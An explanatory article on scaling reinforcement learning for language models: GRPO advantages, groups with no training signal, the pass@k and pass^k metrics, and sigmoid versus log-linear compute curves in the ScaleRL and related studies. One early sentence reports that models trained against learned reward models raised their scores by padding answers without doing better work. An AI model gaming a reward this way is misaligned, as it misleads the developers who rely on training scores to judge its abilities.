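# Scaling reinforcement-learning compute for language models: performance ceilings, new solutions and reliability

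## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works and how its results are measured

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. Since 2024, laboratories have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power for this stage, much of it on tasks whose outcome a program can check.

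The score from such a program is called a verifiable reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against unit tests. The score can be all-or-nothing or graded. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on five kinds of task, a mathematics answer earned 1 or 0, while code earned the fraction of test cases it passed. Earlier methods took the score from a second neural network trained on human preferences, and models learned to raise that score without doing better work, for instance by padding their answers. An automatic check is harder to fool, but it checks only the outcome, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns full reward.

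### One training step

Much of the published research builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. That project scored attempts with a learned reward model, and later work replaced that model with automatic checks.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the model samples a group of G complete attempts, or rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and 16 is common in later work. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. The check then gives attempt i a reward r_i, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward to obtain the attempt's advantage:

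$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. In its plainest form, the update moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, y_i the attempt, and π_θ(y_i | x) the probability that the model gives to that attempt. The gradient term is the direction in which attempt y_i becomes more probable. A positive advantage moves the model that way and a negative one moves it back. The updated model then generates fresh attempts and the cycle repeats.

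Subtracting the mean makes the reward relative to how well the model already does on that prompt. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +0.06, while a lone success among 16 has an advantage of about +0.94. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, estimated this baseline with a separate network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead, which avoids the extra memory and computation.

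The full version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It clips the update, so that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, an attempt stops contributing to further change. It also penalises drift from a reference model, usually the starting model (the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning begins). *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped this penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* kept a small penalty because its starting model had already learned to reason coherently. Researchers call the full set of these choices (loss, batch size, length limit, data filtering, numerical precision) the recipe.

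GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. If a successful attempt contains a wrong turn and a recovery, training therefore reinforces both.

### Groups that carry no signal

If all 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 1, and if all 16 fail, it is 0. In both cases every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that prompt don't change the model, although generating the attempts took as much compute as usual. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the formula becomes zero over zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026).

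How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts per group, about one group in 33,000 is unanimous when p = 0.5, compared with 85% of groups when p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define a band of medium difficulty, with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal.

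The training signal weakens as a group's attempts get closer to being all correct or all incorrect, and it disappears when they are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, a GRPO step on a prompt with k successes in G attempts equals a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G−k))/G. With 16 attempts, this factor is 0.5 for 8 successes and 0.24 for one.

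Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts per prompt. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% contained such groups, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. This is one run on one dataset, and a harder set of problems would give different figures. But the rise fits *DAPO*'s observation that as a model improves, it gets every attempt right on more of its training prompts, and those prompts drop out of the update.

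*DAPO* responded by sampling extra prompts and discarding groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, until the batch was full. With this step added to its other changes, the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 points. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards the hardest prompts along with the easiest, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. It instead spends more attempts on hard prompts, which makes a success much more likely to appear where success is rare but possible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one success 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time.

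If p is zero, larger groups do not help, because outcome rewards alone give GRPO nothing to reinforce on a problem until the model has solved it at least once. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence about cause, since a weaker model would both fail more problems outright and score lower.

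### What counts as training compute

A training step uses computing power to generate attempts, check them and update the parameters. *DAPO*, for example, drew 16 attempts at each of 512 prompts per batch and allowed up to 20,480 tokens per attempt, so generation could produce almost 168 million tokens before any update. Generation is also slow in systems that wait for the whole batch, because the longest attempts determine when it finishes.

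Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, divided their processors into generators, which produce attempts, and trainers, which update the model. Checking the attempts usually requires neither group. In *Scaling Up RL*, the checks ran on separate servers, isolated so that a crashing program could not disturb the training run. Each check began as soon as an attempt finished, while the GPUs did other work.

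Reinforcement-learning compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Training steps are a poor unit because the compute per step varies with the length of the attempts and the number of groups the recipe discards. *DAPO* reports beating an earlier DeepSeek result with half the training steps, but its steps include extra sampling to replace discarded groups. Counting arithmetic operations, as is common for pretraining, would miss the time processors spend waiting, which GPU-hours include. Khatri and colleagues reached about the same final pass rate with much less compute when they reduced this idle time by letting generators run continuously.

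GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of compute because the work done in an hour depends on the chip. *Scaling Up RL* used about 16,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or roughly three weeks on 32 of them. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours on the newer GB200, which does more work per hour, so the gap in compute is wider than the gap in hours.

### Success in one attempt and in many

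Let p_j be the probability that a single attempt solves problem j. Three averages over the problems in a test describe different things:

$$\text{pass@1} = \operatorname{mean}_j\,[\,p_j\,]$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{mean}_j\,[\,1-(1-p_j)^k\,]$$

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \operatorname{mean}_j\,[\,p_j^{\,k}\,]$$

Pass@1, or the pass rate, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it measures coverage, the share of problems solved at least once within k attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it measures reliability. All three are equal when k = 1.

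Nobody observes p_j directly. Testers run n attempts at a problem, count c successes, and estimate the two quantities from the number of ways to choose k attempts:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = \operatorname{mean}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where they tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems with 200 attempts at each. They warn that substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate.

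A larger error is to average the success rates over all problems before calculating pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved, 100 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues report only 70.2%, because the chances differed widely between problems. Three of their examples had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Sampling settings also affect the results. For one smaller model, low randomness gave the best pass@1 and high randomness the best pass@100, so a comparison at one fixed setting can favour one measure over the other.

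Pass@k suits tasks where a check can pick out a good attempt. But if an automated agent fails to change a customer's flight, the customer gets no benefit from seven other attempts that would have worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for such cases, and newer agent tests have adopted it. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports it beside pass@k, and *SEATauBench* (2026) divides it by pass@1 to measure consistency, so an agent whose outcome on each task never varies scores 1.

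### Two models with the same pass rate

Two hypothetical models both have a pass rate of 0.61. The consistent model solves the same 61% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while the variable model has a 61% chance of solving each problem on any attempt.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 100% |
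| Variable model | 0.61 | 0.9995 | 0.02 | 2% |

A leaderboard that shows only pass@1 would rank the two models as equal, even though the consistent model is far more reliable and the variable model has far greater coverage.

The last column concerns the potential effect of further training. In every group of attempts from the consistent model, the attempts are either all correct or all incorrect, so GRPO cannot improve it on these problems with any amount of compute. Almost every group from the variable model contains both correct and incorrect attempts, so training could in principle raise its pass rate on each problem towards 1. That would make the model much more reliable without it solving any new problems, since its pass^8 would rise from 0.02 to nearly 1 while its coverage within eight attempts would hardly change.

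Real systems fall in between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of their retail customer-service tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never.

Coverage is also different from support, which is the set of solutions to which a model gives more than negligible probability. Coverage is a measurement that depends on the number of attempts. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will fail to appear in 100 attempts 99% of the time, though it may well appear in 50,000. Failing to solve a problem in 100 attempts therefore doesn't prove that its solution lies outside the model's support. It is also risky to infer from a correct numerical answer that the support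 includes a sound solution, because lucky guesses count towards coverage. And since a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, the definition of support needs a threshold for "negligible", and researchers choose different ones.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Claims that reinforcement learning has a ceiling can refer to quite different limits.

One meaning of "ceiling" is the asymptote of a training recipe, the pass rate that a fitted curve approaches as training compute grows without limit. Khatri and colleagues use this meaning and found that the ceiling changes with the recipe, for example when the loss is different or the batch is larger. They measure the average pass rate on held-out problems, so this ceiling does not directly measure coverage.

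A run can also stall because the model's outputs have become less random. *DAPO* describes runs in which the attempts within some groups became nearly identical early on. *Scaling Up RL* argues that this loss of variety is especially harmful to GRPO, whose training signal depends on varied attempts. This kind of plateau should end if the training recipe keeps the model exploring.

The most far-reaching claim is that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning and found that training improved the accuracy of the majority answer among K attempts but not pass@K. The team concluded that training had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without adding to its fundamental capabilities. The evidence came from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the team suspected that its narrow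 choice of training questions and simple sampling method were partly responsible for the result. If the claim holds in general, a better training recipe could still raise the pass rate, but it could not lead the model to solutions that were out of reach at the start.

One view is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what the starting model could already do, so performance reaches a limit that neither extra compute nor a different training recipe can remove. The opposing view is that the observed plateaus come from particular recipes and short runs, and that training for longer while preserving randomness in the model's outputs can produce solutions the starting model could not find.

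## Curves that predict performance from training compute

Developers use scaling laws to plan the pretraining of large models. They train a series of small models, fit a curve that relates prediction error to compute, and extend the curve to the planned run. Reinforcement learning had no established counterpart when Khatri and colleagues began their study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first part of a training run, extended the curve, and continued the run to see whether the pass rate matched the prediction. They also used such curves to compare recipes, and combined the best-performing choices into a recipe they named ScaleRL.

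### The formula

The curve relates the pass rate R to the training compute C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the asymptote, where the curve levels off. If the curve is right, A − R₀ is the largest gain training can bring. The rest of the formula gives the share of that gain the model has made after C GPU-hours.

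C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain, since the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid. A larger B makes the gain happen over a narrower range of compute. The curve is a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute, an S-shape that rises slowly, steepens and then flattens.

The midpoint comes well before the plateau. Reaching 90% of the gain takes C = C_mid × 9^(1/B), which is about three times the midpoint compute when B is 1.92, and reaching 99% takes about eleven times. At the midpoint, the slope of the pass rate against the natural logarithm of compute is B(A − R₀)/4, so if two recipes have the same B, the one with more to gain climbs faster there.

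Khatri and colleagues use A to measure how well a recipe can eventually perform, and B and C_mid to measure its efficiency. When a design choice improves A but worsens efficiency, or the reverse, they advise choosing the higher A, reasoning that a large enough compute budget will compensate for slower early progress.

### Fitting the curve

Most of the experiments started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues used Polaris-53K, an open collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total, using up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt.

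The researchers set aside 1,000 problems at random and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each held-out problem, and the average score across those 16,000 attempts gave one point on the curve. Chance variation among the attempts adds little noise to each point, with a standard error of at most 0.004.

The fit excludes the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. During that period, the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly, and less stable recipes often stall or fluctuate. Fitting A, B and C_mid together proved difficult, so the team searched a grid that paired every A from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They calculated the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

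To find out how much A varies by chance, the team ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The fitted values varied by at most 0.015, and the team adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. Three runs are few for such an estimate, and all three used a stable recipe, so less stable recipes may vary more. The margin also applies to each fitted value separately, so a gap of 0.04 between two values could be due to chance.

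### A worked example

The published fits for ScaleRL with its default batch of 768 attempts and with a batch of 2,048 show how the ranking of recipes can depend on the compute budget. The fits don't include a value for R₀, so the pass rates below assume a starting value of 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Default batch (A = 0.610, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542) | Large batch (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909) |
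|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

For the default batch at 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.318, which raised to the power 1.92 gives 0.111. The share of the possible gain achieved is therefore 1/(1 + 0.111), or 90%. The possible gain is 0.31, and adding 90% of it to 0.30 gives 0.58. The same calculation for the large batch gives a share of only 37%.

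On these curves, the default-batch recipe leads by 15 percentage points at 8,000 GPU-hours. The curves cross just before 40,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the large-batch recipe leads by about 3 points. The crossing moves to about 30,000 GPU-hours if the assumed starting value, R₀, is 0.40, and to about 45,000 if it is 0.20.

Additional compute also produces smaller gains further along each curve. With the default batch, increasing compute more than sixfold, from 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, raises the pass rate by less than one point. The large batch is still improving at 100,000 GPU-hours and would need about 163,000 to achieve 99% of its gain.

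### How well the curves predicted longer runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted the large-batch curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the study's longest run, extended it, and trained the model to 100,000. The later measurements stayed close to the extended curve. They repeated the test with Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family that has 16 expert subnetworks and uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched that run up to 45,000.

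Both tests show that reinforcement learning can run stably for a long time, with performance leveling off smoothly. They are less demanding tests of forecasting than the number of GPU-hours suggests, because most of the improvement came before the forecast began. According to the formula, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, the second half of the run added 1.6 points. A forecast of no further progress would have been off by less than the margin of error on A.

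Forecasting from a point before the midpoint is much harder, and the formula explains why. When C is far below C_mid, it reduces to

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}\, C^B$$

A and C_mid now appear only in a single fraction, so early data cannot distinguish a high ceiling that the model approaches slowly from a lower one that it approaches sooner. For example, a hypothetical curve could have the same B as the large-batch curve, but an A of 0.80 and a midpoint of 13,570 GPU-hours. At 3,000 GPU-hours, the large-batch curve gives a pass rate of 0.335 and the hypothetical curve gives 0.336. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they give 0.64 and 0.78.

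Later papers are cautious about the performance ceiling estimated by fitting a sigmoid. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably unless a run is long enough to reach the plateau, and instead fits performance as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits a sigmoid, but only to supplement the results of long runs, because the true ceiling cannot be observed.

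The method saves compute when comparing recipes. The default batch reaches 90% of its gain at about 8,000 GPU-hours, the point where the team ended the fitting period in its 16,000-hour experiments. A laboratory could reject a recipe then and skip the rest of the run. But it would need to know that the recipe was past its midpoint, which a large-batch run has not reached at 8,000 hours.

### Why a sigmoid and not a power law

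Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, which in this setting would be

$$R(C) = A - \frac{D}{C^B}$$

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both forms to the 100,000-hour run. With the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an A of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every held-out problem on every attempt. When they started the fitting window at 5,000 hours, it gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for both windows, and the pass rate in the actual run levelled off near 0.65.

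The two formulas agree once C is much larger than C_mid, where the sigmoid simplifies to a power law with D = (A − R₀)C_mid^B. They differ at low compute because the power law has no lower limit. With the parameters of the large-batch run and R₀ = 0.30, it would give a pass rate of about −9 at 1,500 GPU-hours. To avoid such values, a power law fitted to those early points must have a gentler slope and a higher ceiling, which distorts the forecast.

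The power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fit it to late data, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. A fit that needs late data can't be used to forecast from short runs. Dropping early data also leaves few points to fit, because this kind of training produces few measurements, only about 75 in the longest run.

The preference for a sigmoid is empirical. A pass rate must lie between 0 and 1, so a bounded curve is a natural choice, but other bounded curves exist. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since derived the sigmoid from a simplified model in which training shifts probability between reasoning strategies. Their derivation supports the sigmoid as a local approximation, so it gives weaker support for using the curve to forecast a distant plateau.

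### Five recipes on the same model

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with four published recipes on their 8-billion-parameter model: GRPO as DeepSeek used it, DAPO, and the recipes behind Mistral's reasoning model Magistral and MiniMax's M1. ScaleRL had the highest fitted asymptote, 0.61.

Longer runs matched the forecasts for ScaleRL and MiniMax. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when a growing share of attempts hit the length limit before the model had finished. In the study's runs with a batch size of 768, performance usually broke down once 10–15% of attempts were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. On the same model, ScaleRL's share of cut-off attempts stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. A run with an unstable recipe may therefore never reach the plateau predicted by its fitted curve.

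ScaleRL contains no new algorithm. It takes its loss function, CISPO, and its high-precision output layer from MiniMax, and it shares its continuous exchange between generators and trainers with Magistral's recipe. To keep attempts from growing too long, it interrupts the model's reasoning with a message that time is up and lets the model write its answer.

One team implemented its rivals' methods, which is a common weakness in such comparisons. The team lowered DAPO's upper clipping threshold from 0.28 to 0.26 and replaced its resampling of prompts with a larger batch. They say this gave DAPO a slight advantage, if anything, because its batch was still larger than ScaleRL's after they removed groups that gave no training signal. But the original teams tuned their recipes for other models and data, so the ranking holds for this setup and might differ elsewhere.

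### Changes that raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues developed ScaleRL through a series of shorter experiments. They began with a recipe close to GRPO, changed one element at a time, and looked at how each change affected the fitted curve. In this first round, the loss function and numerical precision had the largest effects on A.

The loss function matters because the model that generates an attempt is often slightly older than the model that learns from it. GRPO, DAPO and CISPO divide the probability that the current model gives each token by the probability that the generating model gave it. When this ratio grows too large, clipping in GRPO and DAPO can drop the token, while CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so the token still contributes. GSPO calculates the ratio for the whole attempt instead of for each token. CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher asymptotes than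 DAPO.

DAPO was also very sensitive to its clipping threshold. Khatri and colleagues obtained an A of 0.530 with an upper threshold of 0.26 and 0.480 with 0.27. CISPO performed almost identically with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO's exact threshold also made little difference once it had the right order of magnitude, but some GSPO runs collapsed without warning. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, so the team chose CISPO.

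Numerical precision affects the same ratio. Generators and trainers use different software, and rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their parameters are identical. Khatri and colleagues followed MiniMax in computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer, which reduces the mismatch, and the asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

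A much simpler change was to stop training on easy problems. ScaleRL tracks the model's pass rate on each training problem and permanently removes the problem once that rate reaches 0.9. At a pass rate of 0.9, about 19% of groups of 16 attempts are all correct and provide no training signal, and that share rises steeply at higher pass rates. The rule assumes that a problem that has become easy will stay easy. Removing easy problems raised the asymptote in the first round of experiments, as did leaving groups without a signal out of the loss calculation.

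Once the recipe was stable, the team varied the scale of training. These are the main fits:

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 8 billion parameters, batch of 768, 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Scout, the larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

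The larger model made the biggest difference and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The larger batch and the longer length limit each raised A by 0.035 but more than quadrupled the GPU-hours at the midpoint, so both help only in long runs.

During the 100,000-hour run, the model trained with the large batch reached pass rates above the default recipe's asymptote. This is stronger evidence for the increase of 0.035 than extrapolation alone, which would not be convincing given the margin of error and the comparison of single runs. The difference between batches of 512 and 768 is well within the margin.

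### Changes that affected only speed

Running generators continuously mainly saved compute. Khatri and colleagues list it in their abstract among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in an appendix they describe it as one of the few that shift the performance ceiling. The ceilings measured with and without it were similar, which favours the abstract's description.

Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation within a group, by the standard deviation across the batch, or not at all. Replacing interruptions with a penalty for long answers did not improve results.

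They also varied the number of attempts per problem while keeping the total batch size fixed. With 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts, A was 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595, and the team judged the curves essentially unchanged. Because the values follow no trend, they also indicate how much single runs can differ by chance.

### When removing a component makes no difference

In a second round of experiments, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version's asymptote, A, lay within the 0.02 margin, including the versions with DAPO's loss and without the 32-bit output layer. Most of the choices that had raised A in the first round therefore made no measurable difference to it in the second, which makes it less clear what raises the ceiling.

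The remaining difference was in speed. To compare speeds, the team set A to the average across the runs for all versions and refitted the curves. B was then 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

One likely explanation is that several components guard against the same problem. Rounding errors can push a token's ratio past the threshold, and DAPO's loss then ignores the token, while CISPO still uses it. A recipe with CISPO should therefore depend less on exact probabilities. The team attributes the large benefit of 32-bit precision under GRPO and DAPO to fewer numerical instabilities. It also found that the precision change still helped Scout with the rest of ScaleRL in place, so a safeguard that is redundant on one model may be necessary on another.

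The other explanation is that the first-round asymptotes were less accurate. The initial recipe became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours. The fit excludes the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and measurements were about 150 GPU-hours apart, leaving about 13 points to estimate three parameters. The 0.02 margin comes from much longer runs of a stable recipe, so the margin for these short runs is probably wider. The 0.05 drop in the asymptote when a threshold moves from 0.26 to 0.27 could be partly noise.

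Both explanations may be right, and either way a component has no fixed effect on the ceiling. Using 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for one fragile recipe on one model. The second round suggests that, on this model, several good recipes have nearly the same ceiling and differ mainly in how quickly and safely they approach it. Among the stable recipes, the clear increases in the ceiling came from a larger model, a larger batch and longer attempts.

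### What the asymptote depends on and what it leaves out

In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues warn: "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" This follows from the formula as long as the recipe stays the same. If a laboratory changes the recipe during a run, for instance by raising the length limit, the curve fitted before the change no longer applies.

The asymptote is also specific to the model and dataset. In these experiments, training with more compute meant repeating the same problems more often. If the large batch consisted of 128 problems with 16 attempts each, the longest run, at 7,400 steps, used each of the roughly 52,000 training problems about 18 times on average. Performance could therefore have flattened partly because there were too few new problems, and the study cannot distinguish this from a limit of the algorithm.

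*How to scale RL* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, treats the curves mainly as a tool for comparing design choices on a given starting model. It notes that the study does not show how other data would change the results or how to choose the starting model. It adds that 8-billion-parameter models can learn to solve most problems of this kind from fine-tuning on reasoning examples alone, so testing stronger models may require harder problems. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly uses the formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law".

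The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so A measures performance on familiar kinds of task. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches, longer attempts and the larger model also improved results on outside tests such as AIME 2024. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems was still rising. The curve would not have shown that plateau. Policy entropy, a measure of the randomness in the model's choices, would not have shown it either, since it followed almost the same path per step for batches of 768 and 2,048.

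The asymptote A is an average pass rate, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across problems. An asymptote of 0.61 would fit both the consistent model and the variable model from the earlier comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the pass rate but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, and a sigmoid fitted to the pass rate would not show that decline.

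*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* applies the same formula to a quantity closer to coverage, the share of training problems that the model has solved at least once so far. The parameter A then estimates the share it would eventually solve. This ceiling can differ widely from the pass-rate ceiling for the same model, so a plateau in the pass rate is not evidence that the model has stopped finding new solutions.

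## Whether the curves hold for other models, tasks and budgets

Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid mainly to one model and measured the pass rate on problems from its training collection. Cheng and colleagues tried the same formula on outside benchmarks. They compared it with a simpler one, in which the pass rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

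Here C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting pass rate R₀, and B_lin is the gain per unit of ln C. Researchers call this log-linear scaling. A straight line has no ceiling, so the two formulas imply very different results for a long run.

### A straight line or a bend

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, twice with GRPO. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. At each step, the model attempted 512 problems 16 times each. The team fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used in the fit. They tested the model on MATH500 and two years of AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning.

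Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid fitted almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems bent towards a plateau. For the run with coding problems, the sigmoid better predicted the average score and most of the benchmark scores, and the straight line overshot by a growing margin. One run of each kind is too few to tell whether the coding problems caused the bend.

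The formulas are hard to tell apart early on because a sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint. Suppose training will raise the pass rate by 30 points in total. The tangent at the midpoint is too high by 0.35 points when the model has made 70% of the gain, by 1.4 points at 80% and by 4.5 points at 90%.

The exponent B determines how much compute the nearly straight stretch of the curve covers. Going from 30% to 70% of the gain takes 2.4 times the compute if B is 1.92, as in ScaleRL's default run, and 23 times if B is 0.54, the value Cheng and colleagues fitted to the mathematics run on MATH500. A test that only doubles the compute can therefore end before the curve has visibly bent.

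A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must stop fitting eventually, though perhaps only at much higher compute. On AIME 2024, the line for the run with coding problems would reach 100% at about 1.3 million GPU-hours, several hundred times the compute in the fitted data.

The ceilings from these short runs are not reliable. On MATH500, the sigmoid for the mathematics run had an asymptote of 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The same run also had an asymptote of 100% on LiveCodeBench, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, even though the model scored 35% at step 200. The other run's asymptote on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values as long-run ceilings.

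Two companies have reported log-linear gains from much larger projects. In April 2026, Meta announced "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning on its Muse Spark model, which Fortune (2026) reported on the company's word. Both pass@1 and pass@16 rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Meta measured them on the training data, so the rise could partly reflect familiarity with those problems. Its use of steps instead of GPU-hours is a smaller concern. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps, so a straight line plotted against one was nearly straight against the other.

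Microsoft AI (2026) designed the system that trained MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". It tracked pass@1 on AIME 2025 and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, which is better evidence of general improvement than a score on training problems. These reports make it more plausible that a well-built system can keep improving for a long time. They don't rule out a later plateau, since a sigmoid with a small B would also produce a long straight stretch.

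### What the approximation theorems prove

The simplified model from which Cheng and colleagues derived the sigmoid also yields the straight line. In it, a language model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. For the scaling results, they assume that there is only one training problem, that all its valid strategies succeed equally often, and that this success rate no longer changes. Training then affects only u, the probability of choosing a valid strategy. As the penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes negligible, u grows according to

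$$\frac{du}{dC} \propto [u(1-u)]^2$$

where training time stands in for compute. Growth is slow while valid strategies are rare, fastest at u = 0.5, and slow again as u approaches 1, which produces an S-shape. The pass rate on other problems rises too, because the derivation assumes that they share features with the training problem and benefit from the same strategies.

By the theorems, when u rises from a to b during training, some sigmoid and some straight line each fit that stretch with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to (b − a)². Halving the width of the stretch cuts the bound to about a quarter. This explains why both formulas fit the same short run. But any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch, with an error that shrinks in the same way. The rate alone is therefore weak support for either formula, and the size of the bounds is more informative.

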